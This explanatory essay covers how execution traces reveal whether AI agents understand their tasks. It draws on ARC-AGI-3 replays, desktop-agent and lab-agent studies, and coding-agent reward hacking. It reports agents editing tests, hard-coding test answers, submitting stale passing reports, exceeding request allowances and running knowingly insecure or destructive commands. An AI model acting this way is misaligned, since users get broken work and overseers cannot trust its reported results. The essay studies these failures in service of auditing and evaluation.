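# Reward-driven agents, aggressive tactics and task understanding: what execution traces can show

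## Agents, rewards and execution traces

An AI agent is a model that works on a task over many steps. It chooses an action, receives a result from its environment (a computer desktop, a code repository, a game) and chooses again. Developers judge agents, and often train them, by what a finished run achieved. Some agents reach a good score by brute repetition or by breaking a rule, which does not by itself show that they failed to understand their situation. The main evidence of what an agent understood is the execution trace, the ordered record of one run, which researchers also call a transcript, trajectory or log.

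### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns that text into actions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models for safety risks, used a common design called ReAct to test nine models on 71 cybersecurity puzzles. Each run opens with one message setting out the model's role and another stating the task. The model's response can include hidden reasoning, visible commentary and a tool call, which is a request to run a command or program. The harness runs the tool, adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again. If the model makes no tool call, the harness inserts a line telling it to continue. The loop stops when the agent submits the right answer or uses up its text allowance.

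The harness also determines what the model can see. In the institute's set-up, it passes earlier messages back to the model but leaves out the earlier reasoning. On long tasks, many harnesses remove more. *ECHO* (2026), which presents a method for training agents on such tasks, compares designs that delete old turns with designs that replace them with summaries, both of which keep the run within the amount of text a model can take in at once. For example, a model at step 200 may have only a two-line summary of step 3.

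The tools in an agent's harness, the software around the model, can affect its behavior more than the prompt does. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) sorted runs by how the agent checked its own answer. When the prompt went from not mentioning checking to requiring it, the share of checks against a reference rose only from 19% to 22%, and about three quarters of runs checked nothing beyond the format. Once the harness included a tool for checking answers, agents used it largely regardless of the prompt. So when a run looks careless, the harness may be part of the cause.

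### Paying for the outcome and paying for the route

When a run ends, a verifier (a test, a program or a judge) scores it. The score may be used only to measure performance. In reinforcement learning it also serves as a reward, and developers adjust the model so that it earns more reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that learns by trial and error to put away a mug, with positive reward for bringing it closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. Developers of today's large models first train them on vast amounts of internet data, then use reinforcement learning to teach particular skills such as mathematics and coding.

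An outcome reward depends only on the final state, such as whether the tests pass or the answer is right. It often takes little computation, and it leaves the agent free to find methods its designers never thought of. But every route to a passing result gets the same reward, so a sound step and a forbidden one in the same successful run can receive equal credit. *DoGBench* (2026), a study of agents that write software documentation, cites experiments by Kim and colleagues in which outcome-only training improved final accuracy while the intermediate reasoning became less accurate and less consistent.

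Rewarding an agent for good intermediate steps can also go wrong. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Human players try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the others. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, not directly for progress, but OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them as they reappeared. It scored 20% more than human players on average, despite catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way round the track.

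A reward only for finishing first would have given the boat nothing in the lagoon, so this story is not quite the warning about outcome rewards that people often take it to be. Google DeepMind (2020) treats the boat as a case of reward shaping, which means rewarding steps on the way to a goal. Such rewards can change which behaviour gets the highest total reward unless they are potential-based. Leaving discounting aside, a potential-based bonus for moving from state *s* to state *s′* equals Φ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*), where Φ is some fixed measure of progress. These bonuses add up to zero around any closed loop, but the targets in the lagoon gave the boat more reward on every lap.

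### What a trace contains

The following trace is invented. The agent's job is to speed up a script that produces a sales report.

| Step | Kind of entry | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instruction | The script must run in under a minute and take its totals from today's orders. The agent must leave the shared database alone. |
| 2 | Written reasoning | A slow query is probably to blame; time the script first. |
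| 3 | Action | Run the script with a timer. |
| 4 | Result | 214 seconds. The log lists a file of saved totals with yesterday's date. |
| 5 | Action | Edit the script so that it reads the saved totals. |
| 6 | Result | The edited script takes 3 seconds, and the report has all its columns. |
| 7 | Final response | The script now runs in 3 seconds. |
| 8 | Score | Running time below 60 seconds, columns present: pass. |

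Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, reduce logs from different agents to a similar vocabulary: user query, tool input, tool output, reflection, error and final response. They separate tool inputs from tool outputs because the agent wrote the inputs and the environment returned the outputs. Under this division, steps 4 and 6 are good evidence of what the environment returned, and steps 3 and 5 are good evidence of what the agent did. Steps 2 and 7 are text the model produced about its own work, which may or may not reflect what drove the action.

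Such a trace omits the model's computation between steps 4 and 5, so a reader cannot tell whether the model registered yesterday's date. It also omits the training history, in which using saved files may have earned the model reward many times. And it covers only one run, so it cannot show whether the agent would have used the file if the date had been a year old or the instruction had mentioned an audit. Running the agent again with those changes might answer that question.

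Some gaps come from the logging. If the harness drops old reasoning, as the institute's did, the auditor can see a plan from step 2 that was no longer in the model's context at step 5. Logs can also lack commentary, which one of the nine models left empty in more than three quarters of its messages.

### Four claims in one sentence

The sentence "agents succeed through aggressive tactics without contextual understanding" makes four claims, and each needs its own evidence. The claims are that the run succeeded, that the tactic was aggressive, that the agent lacked understanding, and (by implication, when the agent learned from rewards) that reward caused the pattern.

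A pass in a trace shows only that the verifier's conditions were met. The report script passed, but it didn't do what its user needed, because the totals the user reads tomorrow morning will still be yesterday's.

"Aggressive" is not a standard technical term. Dharna and colleagues use it for the oversized bets that the poker program Libratus used to beat champion players in 2017, which were legal and very good poker. A narrower working definition is that an agent is aggressive when it pursues a higher score through repetition, escalation, untested commitment or crossing a limit, although it could have checked first. The edit at step 5 counts as untested commitment because the agent never compared the saved totals with the day's orders.

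Even under that definition, researchers need to read the traces as well as count actions. One model in the institute's tests called the answer-submission tool 60,000 times across 710 attempts. The institute linked the count to refusals, since the model kept using the tool to submit statements that it could not comply. Without the text of those submissions, the count looks like a brute-force attempt.

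The published study closest to the whole claim does not examine reward. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on 90 desktop tasks for what they call blind goal-directedness, a bias towards pursuing a goal regardless of feasibility, safety, reliability or context. In one task, the user asks for a 20,000 GB swap partition, an area of disk that serves as spare memory, on a disk far too small for it. Agents that failed through the graphical interface sometimes escalated to low-level disk commands and left the machine unable to start. On average, the models showed the bias in 80.8% of tasks and completed the unwanted action in 41.3%.

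Those figures do not measure how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use, because the researchers refined the tasks in pilot runs until they reliably brought it out. Newer models have also replaced the ones they tested. The study cannot show that reward produced the bias, because the researchers tested finished models and did not vary the training. Reward is easy to identify as the cause of the CoastRunners boat's behaviour, because the agent learned to play from its score. A language model has also learned from a great deal of human text, and it acts under a prompt and inside a harness. Isolating the effect of reward requires comparing models that differ in how developers rewarded them.

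### What understanding would consist of

The claim about understanding is the hardest of the four to test as it stands, so it helps to break it into parts. An agent with contextual understanding has a correct account of how its environment responds to actions (a world model), what the user wants and which limits apply. It also uses that account to decide what to do when the situation changes. An agent can lack any one of these parts and still have the others. The boat agent had learned very well how the lagoon worked, but nothing in its reward referred to the race. Limits are also separate from mechanics, since *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) points out that a change in permission can make the same run compliant without altering its reward.

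For the report script, a researcher could ask the model in a fresh session whether a file with yesterday's date can supply today's totals, and then whether the user would mind. Correct answers would show that the model has this knowledge. To test whether the model uses it when acting, the researcher would change the date on the file and see whether step 5 changes.

The last part matters because an agent that doesn't know something is wrong can leave the same actions in a trace as one that knows and goes ahead anyway. Shayegani and colleagues show both possibilities. In one run, GPT-4.1 opened a text file containing a violent threat, repeated the threat in its notes, and worked out where to click to copy it. Nothing in the notes indicates whether it recognized the threat as a reason to stop. In another, the user asked o4-mini to protect confidential files with a command that opens them to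 everyone on the machine. The model wrote that this was insecure, named a safer setting, and typed the insecure command anyway.

*How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026) describes a milder case from software repair. An agent acknowledged that its fix needed verification, noted that it could not run the necessary server, and submitted the fix anyway.

Changing an agent's prompt gives some idea of how much knowledge it has but doesn't use. When Shayegani and colleagues told agents to pause and reflect before each step, Claude Opus 4's rate of blind goal-directedness fell from 63.3% to 21.1%. A general reminder can't teach a model what file permissions do, so most of that drop probably came from knowledge the model already had but had not applied. Other models improved less, and one got slightly worse.

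Vineis and colleagues mark such gaps more systematically. For each requirement of a task, at each step, they record three yes-or-no facts: whether the agent's next action treats the requirement as settled, whether the agent's own text or tool inputs support that, and whether anything from the environment supports it. Four of the eight combinations are mismatches. In one, called "ungrounded", the agent acts as if the requirement were settled without either kind of support. In the other three, there is at least one kind of support, but the agent acts as if the requirement were not settled.

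The scheme labels the report script ungrounded on the requirement for today's totals. But it records only support for a requirement, not evidence against it, so an agent that overlooked the date gets the same label as one that noticed it and carried on. Vineis and colleagues caution that a mismatch does not establish that the agent's knowledge was wrong.

A third possible explanation for a bad run is that nobody gave the agent the information it needed. *DoGBench* acknowledges that some failures it attributes to the agent having no model of the reader may reflect missing information about how people use the software.

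### Behaviour or inner workings

An agent that passed every such test might understand its task or only behave as if it did, and philosophers have argued over a version of this question for decades. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block imagines a machine that stores every sensible conversation short enough to type in an hour, all written in advance by its programmers. Given a remark, it finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and types the next line. Its replies are always sensible, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because all the cleverness is the programmers'. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. If he is right, traces alone could not settle whether an agent understands its task, however many were collected.

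In *Turing's Brainchild*, Daniel Dennett defends Alan Turing's conversation test and says that whatever thinking is, we should be able to observe it through its effects in the world. This is opposed in spirit to Block's view, although Dennett is not answering Block there. *Behaviorism and psychologism* replies to Block directly and locates the machine's lack of intelligence in its linguistic behaviour instead of its inner processes.

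The table is not a practical worry because it would be too large to build. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* cites a calculation that a table for 50 conversational exchanges would need about 10^22278 entries, far more than the observable universe could hold. The entry acknowledges that this doesn't rule out other kinds of mere simulation. It treats success as evidence that varies in strength. Many long runs against varied and skilled questioners count for much more than one short run, and later failures can still overturn the verdict.

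Another of Block's examples is closer to what someone reading traces will see. Jones, who is not a chess player, plays two grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. The record of either game looks like brilliant chess. If one opponent is removed, Jones has no move to copy, and an observer can discover this without examining how he thinks.

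## Successful runs that rest on a wrong picture of the task

A language model can win a game while writing a confident but false account of its rules. The best-documented cases come from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of 135 small puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation built to test how well people and models cope with something new. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can take up to seven actions with names like ACTION3. Nobody explains what the actions do or what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and the only feedback is that clearing one brings up the next. The score compares the number of actions a player used with the number people needed, and later levels count more.

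### What the replays showed

ARC Prize staff reviewed 160 replays of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The replays come from the public games, which anyone can play. On the semi-private games, which the foundation does not publish, GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% and Opus 0.18%.

The staff wrote out a strategy for each game as the right answer. Coding agents (Codex and Claude Code) then compared the models' reasoning with that strategy to find where the reasoning went wrong. The staff pooled the findings across games, then across the two models, checked them by hand, and identified three common failures.

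In the most frequent failure, a model identified what an action did without working out what it was for. In a game called cd82, Opus had identified by step 4 that ACTION3 rotates a container, and by step 6 that ACTION5 pours paint. To win, the player has to copy a pattern in the top left corner by turning the container the right way and then dipping it. Opus never combined the two facts, and scored 0%.

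Models also mistook unfamiliar games for ones from their training, such as Tetris, Frogger and Pong. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, which is about key combinations, as the arcade game Breakout. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* quotes the model's guess that the central object might be the ball. Because of this loose resemblance, the model wasted many actions testing things that only made sense in Breakout.

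In the third kind of failure, a model cleared a level and then couldn't use what had worked.

The two models also went wrong in different ways. Opus quickly settled on a theory, often a false one, and then executed it "aggressively", as ARC Prize describes it. In the game cn04, it spent the opening clicking around in the belief that the game had a timer and a progress bar, when it had neither. The working definition of an aggressive tactic covers this kind of untested commitment. GPT-5.5 was more likely to state the right idea but less likely to act on it. In ar25, a game about reflection, it named the mirror effect and then drifted through interpretations of the game as Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Tower of Hanoi.

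The evidence for that contrast is weaker than the evidence for the individual cases. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the ordinary test, so the staff reran it in an "analysis mode" meant to draw out fuller descriptions of what it thought was happening. A model that has to keep explaining its interpretation may well list more interpretations. ARC Prize also doesn't report how often the hand check overturned the coding agents' findings, or how many times each failure occurred.

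### Game ka59

The clearest example of a win based on a false theory is in ka59, a game with two characters and two target outlines. Opus cleared level 1 in 37 actions on the mistaken assumption that a click teleported the character it was controlling.

GPT-5.5's account of the same game included a second character that the player can switch to, which ARC Prize counts as correct. If a click switches control between the characters, Opus could easily have mistaken the switch for a jump, because the active character is in a different place after the click. On a level as forgiving as the first, a player who expects a jump and one who expects a switch can make the same moves and get the same results.

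Level 2 requires matching shapes and pushing, but by then Opus's theory had become "click each target to fill it". Opus never recovered and scored 2.04% for the game.

ARC Prize puts a run of ar25 under the same heading, but that run went wrong differently. Opus won level 1 with a correct theory of mirrored movement, which didn't cover everything in level 2. At step 227 it found the new mechanic, a mirror axis that the player can move, but it then began inventing rules about punching holes. Only ka59 therefore shows success based on a false theory.

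*Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (Wu, Passenger and Song, 2026) independently reports the pattern seen in ka59. The team's first agent, which kept its memory as prose summaries, cleared level 1 of a game called wa30 using a theory of "pushable boxes", then failed level 2 by relying on the same theory. It had also guessed from a bar on the screen that its moves were limited, filed the guess under "confirmed mechanics", and treated it as fact from then on.

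These cases count as examples only if the model believed the theory it wrote. In ka59 the behaviour supports this, since Opus followed its theory in level 2 and kept clicking targets.

### How little a win may prove

A short calculation with invented numbers shows why the score alone could not have exposed the false theory. Suppose an observer thinks a player's theory of a game is equally likely to be correct or wrong. The player wins the first level 90% of the time with a correct theory and still wins 60% of the time with a wrong one, because the level is forgiving.

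Bayes' rule gives the observer's new odds after a win:

odds after = odds before × (chance of a win if correct ÷ chance of a win if wrong)

The observer starts at odds of 1 to 1, a probability of 50%. Multiplying those odds by 0.90 ÷ 0.60 = 1.5 gives 1.5 to 1, so the win raises the observer's probability only to 60%.

Now suppose an agent has an 80% chance of winning level 2 if its theory is correct and a 5% chance if its theory is wrong. A win multiplies the odds that the theory is correct by 16, to 24 to 1, which raises the observer's confidence to 96%. A loss multiplies the odds by 0.20 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.21, which lowers the observer's confidence to 24%.

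How much an auditor learns from a win depends mostly on how badly a wrong theory does on that level. The correct theory wins less often on level 2 than on level 1, but a win there is much stronger evidence. Reaching 96% confidence from easy levels alone would take eight wins in a row, assuming each win is independent evidence. If the same loose design lets the wrong theory win every time, a second easy win adds very little to the first. An auditor would learn more by switching to a task on which the suspected theory fails.

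The trace can reveal a misunderstanding sooner. After level 1 of ka59, an observer with the score and these numbers would have been at 60%, while someone who knew the game and read Opus's account of the click could already see that the account was wrong.

### Ignored evidence in laboratory tasks

Working out the rules of an unexplained game is a bit like experimental science, because both involve guessing at something hidden and testing the guess. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times on scientific tasks in eight domains. Some tasks were workflows with a known procedure, such as setting up a molecular simulation. In others, the agent had to discover something, such as which metal ions a solution contains or how a hidden circuit is wired.

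The researchers then had a model label the steps in a sample of traces as proposing a hypothesis, running a test, returning evidence, judging what the evidence meant, updating a belief or committing to an answer. The model also drew arrows between steps, for example from a result to the judgment it supported. With these labels and arrows, the researchers can search for some kinds of bad reasoning. If no arrow leads out of a piece of evidence, the agent collected it and never used it. By contrast, if evidence contradicts a hypothesis and a new hypothesis replaces it, the agent has revised its belief because of a refutation.

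By this method, agents ignored evidence in 68% of traces and revised a belief because evidence refuted it in 26%. In one trace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify a molecule from its spectra. It asked for compounds with the right formula and got a list of 20 that included the answer. It then guessed at structures one by one without going back to the list. In another, the same model simulated the spectrum of its favoured compound and found a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the real sample had three. It wrote that this ruled the compound out, but submitted it anyway, reasoning that simulations can have errors.

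The 68% covers failed runs as well as successful ones, so it is not the share of successful runs that rest on ignored evidence. One unused result is enough to put a trace in the count, so agents that gather more evidence are more likely to be counted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed best of the three models and called the most tools. It ignored evidence in 81% of its traces, against 35% for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, although it also revised its beliefs after a refutation three times as often (41% against 13%). Agents ignored evidence most often in the workflow tasks, the ones they were best at, because following a known procedure produces plenty of output that they don't need to use.

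The low rate of revision is harder to explain away, though an agent whose first hypothesis was right has nothing to revise.

The exact percentages are also uncertain. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the three models tested, labelled the traces, and its agreement with human experts was measured on only 25 of them. The appendix also gives inconsistent figures for some rates. For example, refutation-driven revision appears in 4% of Claude's traces according to the text but 41% according to the table. Another of the three, GPT-4o, dates from 2024, and all three are well behind the best models of late 2026.

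In one experiment, Ríos-García and colleagues took tasks that an agent sometimes solved and sometimes failed, and began new runs with part of an old one. They repeated every tool call from that part so that the environment matched the text, then let the agent continue as if it had taken those steps itself.

In a workflow task that involved training a machine-learning model, agents succeeded more often when they inherited just the first one or two steps of a successful run. In identifying molecules and ions, those early steps helped little, and agents improved only when they inherited nearly the whole successful run, with one or two steps left to take. When they inherited a failed run up to the same late point, they succeeded at most 12% of the time, compared with at least 40% in the workflow task.

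Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that wrong reasoning strongly anchors the agent, which fits what Opus did on level 2 of ka59. But in the ion task, the agents inherited a partly used sample along with the reasoning. The sample is limited, and repeating the failed run's experiments uses it up. An agent that takes over with little solution left may be unable to run the deciding test, however well it reasons. Giving agents the old text and a fresh sample would separate the effect of the reasoning from that of the shortage.

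### The harness as a rival explanation

In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders attribute much of the models' confusion to the benchmark's harness, which discarded a model's private reasoning after every action. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model could still see its recent moves and the brief notes it had attached to them, but not the reasoning behind them.

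Bigio and Sanders changed both settings for GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model than the two in the replays, by keeping its reasoning and summarising old messages instead of dropping them. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. They put the average human tester at 48%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its own model, but the basic finding has held up well. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize commits to reporting scores from two harnesses: the minimal Standard harness and the Provider Adapter, which keeps the model's reasoning and summarises old turns.

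Other researchers have gone further and given models a workspace. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that writes the rules of a game as a Python program, checks the program against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan before making a move. Wu and colleagues gave their later agents a complete log of the game, which they could search with their own scripts. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) also has the model build a simulation of the game and adds a memory system.

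| Model | Minimal harness | Richer harness | Richer result from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% (semi-private games) | 58.12% (public games) | *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.18% (semi-private games) | 46.82% (public games) | Wu and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% (public games) | 38.3% (public games) | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% (public games) | 85.1% (public games) | *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* |

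The first two rows compare different sets of games, which exaggerates the gain, but probably not by much. OpenAI also quotes 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol under the official harness, apparently on the semi-private games, and the gap between 7.8% and 13.3% is much smaller than the gap between 0.43% and 58%. These are the two models whose replays seemed to show that they could not build a picture of a game.

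In the laboratory study, Ríos-García and colleagues attribute only 1.5% of the explained variation in success to the scaffold, their word for the harness, and conclude that work on scaffolds alone cannot repair the reasoning. But the study did not vary memory, which made such a difference in ARC-AGI-3. It compared two simple scaffolds that differ mainly in how the agent writes its tool calls. Both keep the same kind of running history and cut older tool results to 100 characters when the history overflows. In the longest runs, some of the evidence that agents ignored may therefore have been cut from their history.

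Losing information matters most when the agent can't get it back. Lencevicius (2026), in *When the harness decides success*, tested this with short artificial episodes in which a small model, gpt-6-luna, needed a fact it had seen earlier but the harness had since dropped. When the model could look the fact up again, it did so and answered correctly in all 200 episodes, but when it couldn't, it answered correctly in only 15 of 200, about as often as it would by guessing.

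Lencevicius also tried to find out which part of the richer harness helps in ARC-AGI-3, using Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four games. The average score was 9 with the Standard harness, 63 when the harness summarised old turns instead of dropping them, and 72 with the Provider Adapter. This suggests summaries can account for most of the improvement. Lencevicius admits that the estimate is rough. Each average rests on one counted run per game, and two runs of the same game under the same Standard settings scored 58 and 18. He also picked games where the published gap was already large.

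A harness can add more than memory. In *Continual-ARC* (2026), the model Kimi K3.1 Pro cleared 25.8% of levels on its own and 65.8% inside a harness. It did equally well when the researchers wiped what the harness had stored, so the gain came from how the harness made it play.

A better memory probably would not have saved Opus in ka59, if the harness had the same 175,000-character limit when Opus played. Writing out a 64 by 64 grid takes at least 4,096 characters, so the limit allows at most about 42 grids, and a win in 37 actions could fit. Opus may well have formed its false theory with every board of level 1 still in view, although without its own earlier reasoning. It could also recheck the effect of a click by clicking and watching, but it clicked many times in level 2 and kept the theory.

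GPT-5.5's behaviour is easier to attribute to the harness. It kept reconsidering what sort of game it was playing, as one would expect of a model that has to work out the game again before every move. Nobody has published the direct test, which would be to rerun both models on the same games with their reasoning kept between moves.

### What is left of the diagnosis

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. ARC Prize reports that it scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The Standard score bears more directly on understanding, because that harness is minimal and the model can carry forward only what it writes in its notes.

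Astra's notes were compact and looked like code. One reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", where P is the player's position and "empty" means the player is carrying nothing. Others list planned changes to a mechanism in order or give the coordinates of each control. When the foundation gave Astra a harness that let it run programs, Astra wrote separate programs for getting through a maze, fighting guards and predicting patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what happened. A similar check on the click in ka59 might have caught Opus's mistake.

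The action counts are better evidence than good notes, which are only text. On 96.0% of levels, Astra with the Provider Adapter used fewer actions than the median person who finished the level. Brute repetition would have used more actions, and a theory that only works on forgiving levels would have failed later in the game. Astra won many levels of the second kind described in the calculation.

An agent can hold false beliefs during a run and still score almost perfectly. In a game called m0r0, the direction that brings two markers together reverses between levels 4 and 5, and again at level 6. Wu and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 three times, and all three runs carried the old direction into level 5. In two of them, the agent then rewrote its program to require a direction for each new level, and at level 6 it tried both and found the right one within a few actions. In the third, it only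 changed the stored value, carried the new one into level 6, and was wrong again. That run still scored 99.95% over all the games. The belief had been true where the agent formed it, so a more careful reading of level 4 would not have revealed the problem. The run succeeded because the agent corrected itself, which Opus 4.7 did not do in ka59.

The Decoder expected the original replays to strengthen critics who hold that language models match patterns and lack real understanding. The later results count heavily against the critics' view of language models in general, and weaken it for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, which did far better with other harnesses. The view holds up better as a description of particular runs. In ka59, perhaps partly because of the harness, an agent won a level while acting on a false theory, did not find out why it had won, and lost the next level.

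ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about how far a model's harness excuses its mistakes. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness partly because it thinks a general intelligence should be able to decide for itself what is worth writing down. On that view, a model that loses track of the task because it lacks good notes has shown a weakness of its own. OpenAI recommends testing models with the settings its products use. Its position is more useful for judging an agent that people rely on, because they use the model and its harness together. That position also means that a trace from one harness is weak evidence about the same model in another.

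ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence, and points out that the games have fixed mechanics and closed-ended goals. The games also test only an agent's world model. In ka59, nobody has asked the player for anything, and every move the game accepts is allowed.

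## What separates a shortcut from the intended route

Unlike a player in the ARC-AGI-3 games, a coding agent can often do things its user has not allowed, such as rewriting the tests that check its work. Shortcuts depend on the agent being able to take actions it isn't permitted to take.

### Possible runs and compliant runs

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* uses two sets to describe the difference between a shortcut and the intended route. The larger set, *T*, holds every run that the environment makes possible. The smaller set, *C(c)*, holds the runs in *T* that meet the requirements of the context *c*, which includes the user's intent, instructions, permissions and what has happened so far. A reward *R* gives each run a number, and an outcome reward may give a run outside *C(c)* as high a number as one inside it, or higher. On this account, a shortcut is a route toward reward that bypasses the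 requirements.

The experiments use tasks in which breaking the rules pays. Some compliant run always completes the job, so nobody can excuse a violation by saying that the job was impossible otherwise. But the best non-compliant run earns strictly more than the best compliant one:

max *R* over *C(c)* < max *R* over the rest of *T*

A shortcut can earn extra reward through real work or through a false measurement. An agent that exceeds its allowance of calls to an outside service may get more done. An agent that submits an old passing report for software it hasn't repaired raises its score without getting more done. Inspecting the finished work would expose the false report but not the excess calls.

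### Three ways to make a test pass

Suppose a user maintains calendar software and tells an agent to make the failing tests pass. One test fails because it expects February 2024 to have 29 days, but the function that returns the number of days in a month always gives 28 for February. The agent could make this test pass in at least three ways.

| Run | What the trace contains | Score | Answer for February 2028 |
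|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | The agent reads the function, adds the leap-year rule and reruns the tests | Pass | 29 (correct) |
| Special case | The agent reads the test, then adds a line that returns 29 if the year is 2024 | Pass | 28 (wrong) |
| Edited test | The agent opens the test file and changes the expected 29 to 28 | Pass | 28 (wrong) |

All three runs are in *T* and get full marks. Only the repair is in *C(c)*, because the user plainly wants a calendar that works. The example is milder than the tasks in the experiments because its pass-or-fail reward gives the shortcuts the same score as the repair, not a higher one. On a harder bug, the shortcuts would still save the agent a lot of work.

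A reader can tell these runs apart without relying on the agent's written reasoning. The special case contains a year copied from the test, and the third run changes the test file but not the function. Running each version on February 2028, which no test mentions, confirms that only the repair fixed the fault.

Special cases like this turn up in real training data. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined a public set of agent runs that developers had used to train a coding model. The developers had kept each run because its patch, the agent's change to the code, passed the tests. One patch added a special case for the exact item the test checks. Another detected the test's random numbers and returned answers from a table the agent had prewritten.

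Suppose the user's instruction had also said, "We bill every February as 28 days, so change any test that expects something else." The third run would then follow the instruction, and the repair would violate it by changing the bills. The edits, final files and rewards would be the same as before.

A vaguer permission makes it less clear which actions are allowed. "You may edit the tests" lets the agent correct a mistake in the test file, but hardly lets it change a right answer to a wrong one. An auditor therefore needs the exact wording of the instructions and any later message that changed them.

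*Shortcuts and Boundaries* tests the effect of permission by raising the allowance on otherwise identical tasks. In one pair, a model trained with a penalty for violations made 9 outside requests under the lower allowance and 17 under the higher one. Its completed work rose from 0.708 to 1.000, with no violation in either run. The second run helps distinguish this model from one that had simply learned to avoid outside requests, which could also have complied with the lower allowance but would not have used the extra permission.

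### Judging the whole history

Suppose the user tells the agent to leave the tests alone. The agent edits the test, saves a report showing a pass, then repairs the function and restores the test. The final files match those of an honest repair, but the agent still broke the rule, and someone may have relied on the report in the meantime.

The formal account defines compliance over the full run. In its publishing tasks, an agent that has published with out-of-date evidence can renew the evidence afterwards, but the invalid publication stays in the history. Checking limits on totals also requires the history. An agent's outside requests may each look harmless until one takes the agent past its allowance, and spreading them over several accounts doesn't avoid the limit if the accounts share one allowance.

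Requirements can also change during a run. In a task that ended with publishing a sensor release, two versions of one model both did all the work correctly. The owner then changed a validation rule and replaced an earlier approval, but left the work unchanged. One version published under the old approval, while the other obtained a new report and a new approval before publishing. An auditor who compared only the quality of the finished work could not tell the two versions apart.

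An ordinary success rate does not capture such differences. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* also reports "safe completion", the share of runs that complete the task without any violation. On tasks that limit the number of outside requests, three versions of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, all reached the minimum goal in every attempt, but safe completion was 72.9% for the original, 25.0% for a version trained on task reward alone and 91.7% for the version trained with the penalty.

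Safe completion covers only the requirements that someone has turned into a check, and writing those checks is easier in an artificial environment than in an office. It also gives no credit to a run whose only violation is trivial. In one case, an agent repaired the software and obtained truthful passing reports, then rewrote the reports by hand without misstating the result, although the rules required the checking tool to produce them.

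A separate count includes only "profitable" violations, those in runs that earned more than any compliant run could. On the limited-request tasks, the original model broke a requirement in 27.1% of attempts, but profitably in only 12.5%. An auditor who wants to know whether an agent respects limits needs the overall rate. The profitable rate is better evidence that violations can increase earnings, though it doesn't show that the agent broke the rule for that reason.

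### What shortcuts resemble

NIST, the US standards agency, describes reward hacking in terms of "unintended solutions that provide a high reward". "Unintended" is ambiguous because it could cover any solution that nobody foresaw, and many of those are good.

For example, the calendar agent might delete the faulty function and call one from a standard library. Its patch would look nothing like the fix the user had in mind, but a reviewer could recognize it as legitimate because it gives correct answers on dates the tests don't cover and the agent changed nothing it had been told to leave alone.

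Comparing the code with a reference fix is a much weaker check. Of the 3,973 patches Rajan extracted from the training runs, 3,693 differed from the reference. Rajan ran 873 of these, and 530 behaved differently from the reference on some input, but only 169 did so on an input that the task description mentions. A model reviewing those 169 judged 60 to be wrong, 91 harmless and 18 unclear. In 15 of the harmless cases, the agent's patch followed the description more closely than the reference did. A second model agreed on 56 of the 60 patches judged wrong and marked 32 more as wrong. No person labelled any of the patches, so the boundary between wrong and harmless is uncertain.

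Even an agent trying to cheat may produce a legitimate solution, since the shortest patch that passes the tests for a small bug is often the real fix. Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 for patches that would pass the tests without solving the problem. When the model couldn't see the reference fix, 28 of its 91 passing patches still matched that fix.

These signs can't separate a shortcut from the intended route when nobody has decided how general the solution must be. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* mentions an evolved circuit that picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead of generating its own oscillations. Whether that is a clever solution or a shortcut depends on whether the circuit had to work in another room.

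It can also be unclear whether looking things up is a shortcut. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026), written by staff at Poolside, a company that trains coding models, describes an agent that searched for problems similar to its task and found a published program that was close to the task but not a copy of the answer. They decline to call this cheating outright, because relating a new problem to solved ones is an important engineering skill.

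Honest errors are harder to separate from shortcuts. Suppose the calendar agent adds a rule that every fourth year is a leap year. The test passes, but the function now wrongly treats 2100 as a leap year. This looks like an honest error because the rule is general, covers many dates outside the test, and fails for a reason unrelated to the test. By contrast, a special case fits the tests exactly and little else, so Rajan's patch with the table of prepared answers is very unlikely to have been an accident.

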